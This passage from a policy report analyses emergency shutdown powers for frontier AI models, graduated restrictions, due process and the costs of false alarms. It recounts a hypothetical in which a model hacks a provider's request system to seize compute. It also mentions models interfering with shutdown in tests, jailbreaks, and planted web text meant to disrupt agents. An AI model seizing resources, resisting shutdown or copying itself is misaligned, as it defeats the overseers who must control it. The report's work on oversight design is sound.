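1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, finds that there has been a covered incident, and orders the company to act. Neither of the other two can veto the order.
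2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and its operating records, tells affected users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department checks this through an audit, an inspection or similar means.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as refusal.
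5. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, within 60 days of its date.

The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the finding behind the order and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

Requiring compliance during the appeal makes sense in an emergency. Counting silence as refusal keeps the company from getting stuck waiting for an answer before it can go to court, but it also lets the Secretary reject a petition without reading it. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons for the order, so the company might have to write its petition without knowing the evidence.

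The bill also sets no end date for an order. If the company repairs the fault on day ten, the 48 hours for reconsideration will have passed, and the bill has no procedure for a new request based on changed facts. After day 60, the bill also provides no way for the company to go to court, even if the model is still offline. The Secretary could lift the order at any time but would never have to decide whether to continue it.

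Only the company that received the order can use this procedure. In June 2026, the known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, while Anthropic negotiated. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue, so the law should also let customers who lose a service seek review.

Court review may come too late. The D.C. Circuit could suspend an order while it considers the case, but on April 8, 2026, it refused to do so for a related Pentagon designation of Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, promised to work quickly and set oral argument for May 19, almost six weeks later. Judge Lin acted faster, temporarily blocking the government's measures on March 26, about four weeks after the first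 of them. AEI, a Washington think tank, attributes the different results partly to the different statutes before the two courts. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so even Judge Lin's pace would have been too slow to shorten that suspension.

### The European and British versions

The European Commission's procedure gives a company more chance to respond. Its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding instead of restricting the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission decides whether to act. The AI Act, by reference to EU product law, gives the provider at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.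 The Commission must also give its reasons, which the American bill does not require.

A company can challenge a binding Commission decision before the EU's General Court within two months, about as long as the American bill allows. The challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension.

The amendment proposed in the UK in May 2026 also provided for a challenge in court. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that by September the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

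### When US law allows action before a hearing

The US constitution forbids the government to take away a person's or company's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to object beforehand. Courts apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. A court weighs:

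- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the procedure leads to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

The closest precedent for a shutdown order is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, from 1981. A federal statute let officials close a coal mine at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger. The mining company could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The closure order lapsed after 30 days unless there had been a hearing. A lower court thought five days was too long. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because protecting public health and safety can justify acting before a hearing, and because the statute combined fairly specific criteria with prompt review.

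The AI Kill Switch Act copies the quick action and the five-day answer but has no counterpart to the 30-day limit. Its criteria are also looser, since a "loss-of-control scenario" could cover an agent that cheats on a programming task. A mine inspector has visited the mine, whereas an official dealing with an AI model might have only a competitor's report. Under the *Mathews* test, all three differences increase the risk of a mistake that a simple safeguard could have prevented. A court might still uphold the statute as a whole but strike down a particular order.

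Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same test and found that the Pentagon had no urgent reason to skip a hearing. Her example of real urgency was freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, because a warning would let the group move it. Without such a reason, the government had to notify Anthropic, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. Anthropic could then have explained that it had no way to reach the Pentagon's copies.

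An intrusion in progress would almost certainly justify issuing an order before a hearing. A jailbreak that nobody has used in an attack is a weaker case, and a worry about a company's future models is weaker still. The justification also weakens with time. Officials who had a day to judge the Fable 5 jailbreak could reasonably say they couldn't wait for a written reply, but they couldn't reasonably have said that about the following two weeks.

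### What protection of speech adds

The First Amendment protects a company from punishment for its opinions, even when the government has the power to restrict it for other reasons. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's own announcements showed its main purpose was retaliation, and that the government had offered no legitimate security reason for such sweeping measures. She wrote that courts must still perform their own role when they defer to the government on national security.

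A company that received a shutdown order could make a similar claim. Rozenshtein recounts that in June, Hegseth responded to the export order by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers could have cited that remark, but it would have been weak evidence of Commerce's motives because Hegseth leads a different department.

The law is unsettled on whether a model's answers are protected speech. A summary in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* warns that denying them protection could burden human speech online. A general suspension would also affect users' right to receive information. An order that stops agents from entering other people's networks should be fairly easy to defend because it concerns conduct, but one that stops a model from discussing a subject would invite much stricter review.

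### Five safeguards

Written reasons would have helped in both of Anthropic's disputes if they had come with the order. The Pentagon's memorandum did little good because Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding that information than it seems, because the government eventually filed the entire record in public. If some evidence is classified, the company should get an unclassified summary and a judge should see the rest. The written reasons should also cover the practical questions that Feldgoise and colleagues raise, including who will carry out the measure and how anyone will verify that it worked.

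A technical finding by a separate body is harder to arrange. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head might give the order. Wilf-Townsend would give more of the testing to outside organisations whose leaders an official can't dismiss "by letter on a Friday evening". *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes a California proposal to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies, so that they would already know the systems when an emergency began.

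Outside bodies can fail too. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and others in Gujarat, India, where pollution auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspected systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law could copy those payment rules. It should probably not give a private body a veto over the government, since the Supreme Court limits how much government power Congress can give private parties. Instead, the body could publish a finding that the official must answer before extending an order.

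Treating models equally requires deciding which ones are comparable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to justify a restriction. An authority can consider whether a model gives adversaries anything they can't already get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Under the first approach, the Fable 5 jailbreak did little to justify a restriction, because other models found the same flaws. Under the second, the government should also have restricted those other models, including a Chinese one.

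A strict rule of equal treatment could therefore turn one unnecessary suspension into several. It could also stop an authority from acting on each company as evidence about it arrives. Requiring the authority to explain in writing why the order covers one model and not its closest rivals would expose favouritism without causing either problem. Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical capacity for such comparisons, which is another reason to involve the separate body.

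Automatic expiry forces someone to decide again, but it achieves little if the same official can renew the order, as the repeated orders for the Campbell coal plant suggest. US surveillance law has a better model. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply within seven days to a special court whose judges routinely handle classified evidence. An AI law could likewise let an official impose a short restriction and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

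Requiring the government to compensate companies for lost AI revenue would make officials more careful, but full payment could reach hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks and lead an official to hesitate in a real emergency. American courts often refuse compensation when the government closes a business to protect the public. In 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that a New Jersey town owed nothing to the owner of a flea market it had shut for about five months after unexploded shells turned up on the site. A reasonable compromise would be to pay only if a court found that the official had no reasonable basis for issuing the order or kept it in force after that basis was gone.

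### Conflicting orders

The US government may want to be able to shut a model down and also to guarantee that it keeps running. The AI Kill Switch Act is in tension with the June 2026 security memorandum, which opposes letting companies disable AI that American forces depend on. The two are compatible only if the law treats the military's copies separately. An order to Anthropic wouldn't stop those copies anyway, because Anthropic can't reach them. The law should name a defence official who has to stop them if they develop the same fault as other copies.

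A state and the federal government could also give opposite instructions. California might order a shutdown while the federal government used the Defense Production Act to require continued service, as Hegseth threatened to do in February. A valid federal order would normally prevail, but conflicts are harder to resolve when federal law is unclear or doesn't address the issue. After *Slaughter*, the FTC claimed in a policy statement that its general consumer protection statute could override some state AI laws, although the statute doesn't expressly provide for this, as an article in Lawfare explains. A company facing a state shutdown order could use that argument to delay complying. Congress could prevent the delay by letting state emergency orders stand for a few days unless a federal court blocks them.

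What a government can stop depends on where the company and its servers are. France can have a US company's service withdrawn from French users, but the US government can stop the company's inference everywhere, including for French hospitals. In September, Hale's headline quoted the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States.

Allied governments need to agree in advance on how to handle these orders, because nobody will negotiate that in the first hours of an emergency. At a minimum, the authority in the company's home country should tell its foreign counterparts as soon as it issues an order and say whether their governments' security teams can keep access. Such agreements are hard to reach when the rules are unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration had not released its new framework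 for frontier models by October, which left it unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

### The invented case, hour by hour

The law could let the company act first, give a department head the power to issue a 72-hour order, and require a judge to approve any extension. The 72-hour limit is a guess, but OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations within a day of comparing records.

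| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Owners of outside networks report intrusions to the company and the authority |
| Hour 2 | The company matches the reports to 30 accounts, blocks their agents from outside systems and notifies the authority |
| Hour 10 | Agents in 40 more accounts enter outside networks |
| Hour 12 | The department head orders the company to block all customers' agents from outside systems for 72 hours, and gives written reasons |
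| Hour 20 | The company replies that some hospitals use agents to order medicines |
| Hour 24 | The department head exempts those agents, after the company confirms that they can reach only listed suppliers |
| Hour 60 | The technical body reports that thieves used stolen keys to run agents in all 70 accounts |
| Hour 70 | The company has replaced the keys, and no new intrusions have appeared |
| Hour 84 | The order expires, because the department head has no evidence to justify an extension |

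The company and its customers can go to court at any time after hour 12. If intrusions were continuing at hour 70, the department head would take the technical report to a judge, who could extend or narrow the order. If the department head had rejected technical staff's advice to act at hour 12, the legislature would receive a report of that refusal.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary might have no power to issue the order, because thieves had directed the agents. If the Secretary issued one anyway at hour 12, the company would have until hour 60, when the technical report arrived, to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary could wait until hour 180 to respond, four days after the alternative order had expired. The restriction would continue until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

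## Building the steps between normal service and shutdown

In the invented case, the department head could order the company to cut agents off from outside systems and leave everything else running. The order would have been useless if the company had not already built a way to do this. A law that relies on narrow restrictions therefore has to specify which controls companies must build before an emergency.

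### How the graduated approach reached Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act appears to take its graduated steps from *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 plan by O'Brien and colleagues. They adapted the routines of cybersecurity teams, which prepare their tools and agree who may use them before an attack. Their measures fall into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. A company would combine them to fit the danger. Filtering answers is suited to preventing the spread of biological weapon designs, while a rate limit can slow the mass production of misinformation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the five groups and adds that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring.

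The paper's term later appeared in the bill before the U.S. Congress, whose main section has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title. But the bill gives most of the graduated steps little force. The only mandatory controls are stopping inference, ending or suspending access, and shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model, disable one of its capabilities, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. Where the bill grants the power to issue orders, it mentions only the mandatory controls.

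An official could still argue for ordering a milder step, because an order must be proportionate and "may include" the mandatory actions, which doesn't rule out others. Blocking one capability might also count as suspending a "use pattern". But such an order wouldn't help if the company had never built the necessary control.

In a press release, Rep. Ted Lieu's office promises tools ranging "from initial slow down to a full shutdown". Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, also reads the bill as a graduated response and warns that the controls will be costly to build. The bill is clearly meant to create a graduated response, but most of that response depends on a rule the department has yet to write.

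The bill has two related gaps. It requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule, but does not expressly require this when the Secretary issues an order. It also requires the department to publish voluntary standards, but only for shutdown, and these are due three months after the rule's deadline.

Adding the milder steps to the mandatory list would fix most of this, because the power to issue orders already refers to that list. Another sentence could require the Secretary to weigh the effect on critical services before issuing each order.

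### Limits on named accounts

The narrowest step is to suspend an account by withdrawing its access key or blocking its network address. This can take effect within minutes, or automatically. It stops an abuser the company has identified, but that customer and anyone who uses the customer's product lose service.

Disabling an abuser's account fails if they have other accounts or stolen keys, and it can't undo harm. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the account may contain the danger at first, but not once the design has circulated.

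### Rate limits

A company can cap the number of prompts, end users, applications built on the model, or tool calls the model makes. A tool call is a model's request to do something, such as open a file or run a command, so this cap matters most for agents. An operator can usually change an existing cap within minutes.

Suppose an intrusion takes 600 tool calls and an agent makes one every two seconds, so the intrusion takes 20 minutes. Capping each account at 60 calls an hour stretches it to ten hours, which gives the victim more time to notice. But a thief who controls 30 accounts and can divide the work among them can make 1,800 calls an hour and still finish in 20 minutes.

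The cap could also follow each customer's recent use, as a stock's price band follows its average price. That would catch a sudden burst from a stolen key while sparing customers whose use is heavy but steady. A thief could get around it by increasing use gradually.

### Removing tools and network access

Removing an agent's tools stops it from browsing, running programs or logging in to other systems, though it can still answer questions. This step stops intrusions and unwanted purchases, and people who only chat with the model would hardly notice it, but it hurts businesses whose agents order supplies, test software or handle customers' accounts.

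How fast a developer can disable a tool depends on who runs it. A developer can quickly switch off a web search that runs on its own servers. If the customer's program does the browsing, the developer has to block the model's requests for that tool or ask the customer to disconnect it. Some customers' programs run any command the model writes, so an agent could keep acting through what looks like ordinary text. Programs the agent has already started also keep running.

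O'Brien and colleagues include a related limit on autonomy, which stops a model from setting itself new tasks or carrying out tasks but still lets it answer questions. This could help when officials know that agents are causing harm but don't know which tool the agents are using.

### Blocking one capability: the Fable 5 classifier

After the June suspension, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5. In over 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

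The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique. Even there, if 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending an account after 20 attempts would cut the chance to 18 percent per account, so the filter works better in combination with account limits. Anthropic says the occasional answer that gets past the classifier may lack the detail an attacker would need, but on a more dangerous subject, an answer that got past a filter might be detailed enough to use.

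The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive before the new classifier began refusing harmless coding requests more often. These refusals are most likely to affect programmers and security staff, whose work resembles an attacker's.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes the restriction less disruptive but also less effective. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse, but if it answers, the user may get much the same help. This kind of fallback makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the newer model has.

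Building a precise filter takes time. Anthropic's coding classifier was ready in less than three weeks, which is fast for a new safeguard but slow for an emergency. A broad block can come first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which in August reduced the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists were still waiting to use Fable 5 for that work.

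An emergency order could follow the same sequence, blocking a whole subject within an hour and narrowing the block as the company learned more. The order would need to set a date for reviewing the block, because the company might otherwise have little reason to narrow it quickly.

Filters can also react to text that the user never wrote. The checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An outsider might plant suspicious text on a web page to interrupt the agents that visit it.

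Users should know when a restriction affects them. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at some AI model development work without telling users. After an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible, as Simon Willison recounts on his blog. A hidden restriction would be especially risky in an emergency, when a hospital or power company might unknowingly rely on a weakened answer. A law could let officials delay notice to suspected attackers only.

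### Returning to an earlier version

If a danger comes from a new model's abilities, the company can send everyone's requests to the previous model. Users keep a weaker service, and applications that depend on something only the new model can do break. The switch can take minutes if the older model is already running on enough servers.

Rolling back to an older model fails if that model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues would let a company withdraw earlier versions as well when it can't tell whether a rollback would solve the problem.

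Customers also have to be ready for the switch. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically when a classifier blocks a request, but businesses that build on its API have to set this up themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal reaches the customer's program as a normal response with a label, not as an error, so a program that watches only for errors could miss it.

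Anthropic's built-in fallback switches models only after a classifier refusal, not after a rate limit, an overload or a server error. A customer who relied on it alone might therefore have no fallback if Anthropic withdrew the model.

The customer's quota on the older model may also be too small. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 requests a minute and the filter normally refuses 2 percent of them. A quota of 1,000 requests a minute on the older model easily covers those 200 refusals. If the company withdraws the new model, all 10,000 requests go to the older one and nine in ten fail. Anthropic warns customers that if the quota is too small, fallback requests will end in refusals under load.

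IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages at technology companies, logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after the June suspension. The log gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had shown similar errors earlier that week, so the errors may not have been related to displaced Fable 5 customers. A law should still require companies to show that a backup model can handle the traffic from a suspended one.

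### Restricting access to vetted users

The company can also limit access to customers it has vetted beforehand, which stops misuse by strangers when nobody can tell which accounts are dangerous. Mythos 5 came back this way in June. Drawing up the terms took two weeks, but the switch could take minutes if the list were agreed in advance. Anthropic already vets some security specialists through its Cyber Verification Program, so part of the work is done.

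Limiting access to vetted customers cuts off everyone else, including small firms that never had time to apply. Attackers may also break into a vetted customer's account. And vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misbehaving by itself, which O'Brien and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical case.

In one scenario, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, one running copy of the model hacks into the system that carries other customers' requests and replaces some of those requests with its own. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15 percent of requests get unrelated answers, and the share climbs to 30 percent over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small list of essential users once unsatisfactory responses reach 3 percent. The listed users still get unrelated answers to about 15 percent of their requests.

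By 5 am, staff have worked out that someone or something has hacked the service. The head of the security team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the company's written plan allows it. They find out only later that the model itself was responsible.

The automatic limit in this example may also have been slower to trip than it looks. Only people could mark an answer as unsatisfactory, and they saw only about a tenth of the faulty answers because programs received the rest. If the limit counted all responses, it would have tripped only when about 30 percent were wrong.

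### Stopping all inference

A full shutdown is the only step that works when the company can't identify the dangerous accounts, tools or abilities. It hurts every user, including those with no working fallback.

Computers can stop serving a model within minutes, but organisations take longer to act. Anthropic's public notice of the June suspension went up at 8:50 pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). That time included reading the order and deciding how to comply. A standard order form with a field for each available step would shorten the delay.

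A shutdown order should stop the model without destroying it. *Deployment Corrections* lists deletion of the model and its data as one form of shutdown, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve both the weights and the operating records. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild steps, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. They suggest automatic action when waiting for a person would be too slow, and human judgement for dangers that nobody predicted. More than one person can have the power to stop a system. At Toyota, for example, any production-line worker can pull a cord to halt the line. An AI company could similarly let any senior engineer on duty remove agents' tools, and require two senior engineers to agree before stopping all inference.

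### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

A sudden stop can leave an agent's work half finished. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal on the company's managed service for agents ends the agent's turn and leaves its session idle. If an older model takes over partway through a streamed answer, it receives the text written so far but not the tool calls. If the answer isn't streamed, the older model starts over without the partial work.

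Suppose an agent is paying 200 suppliers and stops after 120. A replacement without a reliable record might pay some suppliers twice. The customer can prevent this by keeping a list of completed payments outside the model, and by giving each payment a unique number so that the bank rejects duplicates.

The customer may also misread a stop as an ordinary failure. In testing software published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an agent that meets a refusal either retries or stops, depending on its settings. If it stops, it typically scores zero, the same score as for failing the task. A business that can't tell the two apart could waste hours looking for a bug in its own program. Each restriction should therefore trigger a distinct message that names the affected function and indicates whether to retry.

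A law could let agents that show no sign of trouble finish their current action, save a record and stop within ten minutes. Agents in suspect accounts should stop at once, because ten minutes is long enough for an agent to erase evidence or start a program on another server. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the ten-minute timer has to run somewhere the agent can't change it.

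### Resellers

The June suspension spread through resellers at Anthropic's request. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Other models stayed available. The office software company Notion announced at 11:04 pm Eastern time, more than five and a half hours after the letter, that it had disabled Fable 5. Customers' custom agents would run on Opus 4.8 instead, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

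Notion's customers kept their agents because Notion had another model to offer them. A reseller without an alternative would have had to switch the feature off, and its customers might not have known which AI model they had been using.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to record who hosts a model, who has a full copy and who reaches it through an interface, and to sign contracts that make partners carry out the developer's restrictions. A law could turn both into duties and give each reseller an hour to comply and confirm. Without these duties, a developer could stop its own servers and still not know whether customers were using the model elsewhere.

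Contracts can also make it harder to stop a system. Many service agreements promise that a system will be available for a minimum share of the time, and a developer that breaks this promise may owe refunds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, so that developers don't rush to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying refunds.

### Critical services and the list of protected users

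A hospital that uses AI to prioritise scans needs another way to prioritise them if the model stops. The fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or more staff. O'Brien and colleagues propose that model providers write the need for a fallback into contracts with safety-critical customers and contact those customers first in an emergency. They add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

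Finding these customers takes work because a hospital may buy its scheduling program from a software company, and only the software company has an account with the AI developer. The list of protected users should therefore record uses as well as account holders. Software companies could declare which of their customers run critical services and give them separate access keys, so that cutting off one key wouldn't affect the rest.

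For each protected use, the list could record:

- the function that needs the model, and the outside systems it has to reach;
- a person who can answer the phone at any hour;
- the fallback, and how long the service can run safely on it;
- the date when someone last checked the entry.

The company could keep the list of critical users, since it knows its customers. The authority could hold a confidential copy and inspect a sample every three months. Without such checks, the list could leave out critical users, as the Texas grid's list left out gas suppliers in 2021.

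Being on the list shouldn't give an account unlimited access. In the invented case, 400 business customers run critical services. If each of their accounts independently had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 98 percent. A protected account should therefore keep only its listed function during an emergency, just as the hospital agents may reach only their listed suppliers.

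### Open weights, stolen copies and internal models

These steps control a service, so they mostly don't work on a copy of the model that someone else runs. Accounts and quotas are part of the developer's service. A classifier like the one on Fable 5 is a separate program, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. An authority could still order a company that hosts an open-weight model to apply all these steps, but customers could run the weights elsewhere.

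The developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one, and it may not know the copy exists. O'Brien and colleagues add that attackers might reconstruct a model from its answers, or that a model might copy itself to other machines. They see cloud companies as a second point of control, because most large-scale use of AI needs big clusters of chips. A cloud company could identify who was running a dangerous model and shut the model down. They suggest identity checks on large renters, such as a new customer who wants more than 1,000 chips for three months, and a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement. These measures could catch a thief who served the model to thousands of people, but probably not one who ran a single copy for one attack.

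A developer has full control over a model used only inside the company, but there are no customers to suspend. A list of vetted users wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's agents in July, because OpenAI's own staff were running the tests. Removing network access and stopping inference would still work, but the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require either control for a purely internal model. The law could require both for any model above its size threshold, including those used only internally.

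### The steps in the invented case

The company can skip or combine steps. At hour 2, for example, it blocks outside access for agents in the 30 accounts, which combines a tool restriction with a limit to named accounts.

| Step | What the company does | When it fits | Who is affected | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit named accounts | Suspends the 30 accounts until it has replaced their keys | Its records match the reported intrusions | 30 business customers and their users | Thieves hold keys to other accounts |
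| Limit rates | Caps every agent's tool calls at the customer's usual level | Other accounts show sudden bursts | Customers with unusually large jobs | Thieves work slowly or use many accounts |
| Remove tools | Blocks all customers' agents from outside systems, except for protected uses | Agents in more accounts enter outside networks | Businesses whose agents work on outside systems | Programs that agents started earlier keep running |
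| Block one capability | Refuses requests to find or exploit software flaws | Intrusions continue and depend on that ability | Security teams and many programmers | Attackers reword their requests |
| Return to an earlier version | Moves everyone to the previous model | Tests show that the previous model can't carry out the intrusions | All 100 million weekly users get a weaker service | The older model lacks capacity or has the same fault |
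| Restrict to vetted users | Keeps only the 400 critical services, each for its listed function | Nobody can tell which other accounts are safe | The other 49,600 business customers and nearly all individual users | Thieves use a protected account, or the model itself is at fault |
| Stop all inference | Stops the model on its own servers and has resellers do the same | The model itself is causing the intrusions, or narrower steps have failed | Everyone, including the 400 critical services, which move to their fallbacks | Stolen copies and programs on other servers keep running |

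## Weighing false alarms against missed emergencies

Every restriction does some damage if the emergency turns out to be a false alarm. Whether a step is worth taking depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the emergency is real;
- L, the loss if nobody acts;
- r, the share of that loss the step would prevent;
- C, the cost of the step itself.

An authority should act if p × r × L, the loss that the step prevents on average, is greater than the step's cost, C. That cost arises whether or not the emergency is real.

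### Full shutdown or 30 suspended accounts

In the hypothetical case, the intrusions from 30 accounts may be the start of an attack that would do $5 billion of damage. A three-day full shutdown would cost $150 million and prevent 60 percent of that damage, or $3 billion. The rest would still occur because programs that the agents had already started elsewhere would keep running. The shutdown is therefore better than doing nothing when p, the probability that the attack is real, is above $150 million ÷ $3 billion, or 5 percent.

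But the company can also suspend just the 30 accounts, which costs $1 million and prevents 50 percent of the damage. A full shutdown prevents only another 10 percent, or $500 million, and costs another $149 million. It is therefore worth the extra cost only when p is above 149 ÷ 500, or about 30 percent.

The table gives the average total cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, counting both the restriction and the damage it fails to prevent.

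| Chance that the emergency is real | Do nothing | Suspend 30 accounts | Shut down for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 | 26 | 170 |
| 5 percent | 250 | 126 | 250 |
| 8.7 percent | 435 | 219 | 324 |
| 30 percent | 1,500 | 751 | 750 |
| 60 percent | 3,000 | 1,501 | 1,350 |

When a very accurate weekly alarm goes off, it has an 8.7 percent chance of being right. At that probability, a shutdown is better than doing nothing but costs about $105 million more on average than suspending the accounts. An official who compared the shutdown only with doing nothing would order it far too readily.

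The comparison also depends on which steps the company has built. Blocking all agents from outside systems might cost $20 million and prevent 58 percent of the damage. Adding this step to the account suspensions would be worthwhile once p passed about 5 percent. A full shutdown would then cost another $130 million and prevent only another $100 million of damage, so it would not be worthwhile even if the emergency were certain. Without the middle step, the official would have to choose between account suspensions, which might be too weak, and a full shutdown, which is very expensive.

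Delaying the shutdown decision can also help. Suppose the damage builds up evenly over three days, and an investigation will show within 12 hours whether the emergency is real. Suspending the accounts at once and deciding on a shutdown at hour 12 is better than shutting down immediately for any p below about 64 percent, even if the delayed shutdown costs as much. If most of the damage would happen in the first few hours, waiting loses its advantage.

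### How the inputs change the answer

| Assumption | Shutdown beats doing nothing when p is above | Shutdown beats suspending 30 accounts when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| The loss would be $1 billion | 25 percent | Never |
| The loss would be $50 billion | 0.5 percent | 3 percent |
| Suspending the accounts prevents only 20 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent |
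| Few customers have a fallback, so a shutdown costs $600 million | 20 percent | Never |
| Most customers have a fallback, so a shutdown costs $50 million | 1.7 percent | 10 percent |
| Half the damage happens anyway through rival models | 10 percent | 60 percent |

When a company helps its customers prepare fallbacks for an interruption, a mistaken shutdown does less harm, so the authority can more easily justify acting on weak evidence.

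People who misuse a model can switch to a rival when it is restricted. If half of them would switch and cause the same damage, the restriction prevents only half as much harm. If all of them would, r is close to zero and no value of p justifies the restriction. Rival models matter much less when the model itself is at fault, because stopping it doesn't send anyone to a competitor.

In June 2026, Anthropic's models already had close substitutes. Krikorian cites a simulated cyberattack by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and Mythos Preview was not the model the government restricted. Krikorian also notes that two Chinese developers released strong models with open weights that week. He concedes that a restriction can still "buy friction and time". For example,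 if attackers need two days to adapt to another model and the victims change their passwords in that time, the restriction has prevented damage.

The $150 million is as uncertain as the other inputs. It would follow, for example, if the 50,000 business customers lost an average of $500 a day each and the 100 million weekly users lost 25 cents a day each. C should count the loss to society, which can be less than the developer's lost revenue. If a customer pays a rival for three days and gets the same work done, the revenue the developer loses goes to the rival.

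### What Italy's ChatGPT ban cost

There seems to be no public estimate of customers' losses from the June 2026 suspension. The most closely studied government restriction is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. On March 31 the Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until April 28. The ban came without warning and applied to only one country, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

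The best-known result is out of date. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, across Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Output meant publishing a finished version of a program, which only about 2.4 percent of the users did on any given day. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

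The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used a larger sample of over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the ban and four after it began. Unlike the earlier paper, it found no significant overall effect on output. Italian users did become about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request). But users with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023 and beginners didn't notice.

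Over a longer period, the ban seems to have done more harm. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italian programmers' productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes combined, fell by 6.4 percent, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent. Less experienced programmers lost the most productivity, which contradicts the short-term result.

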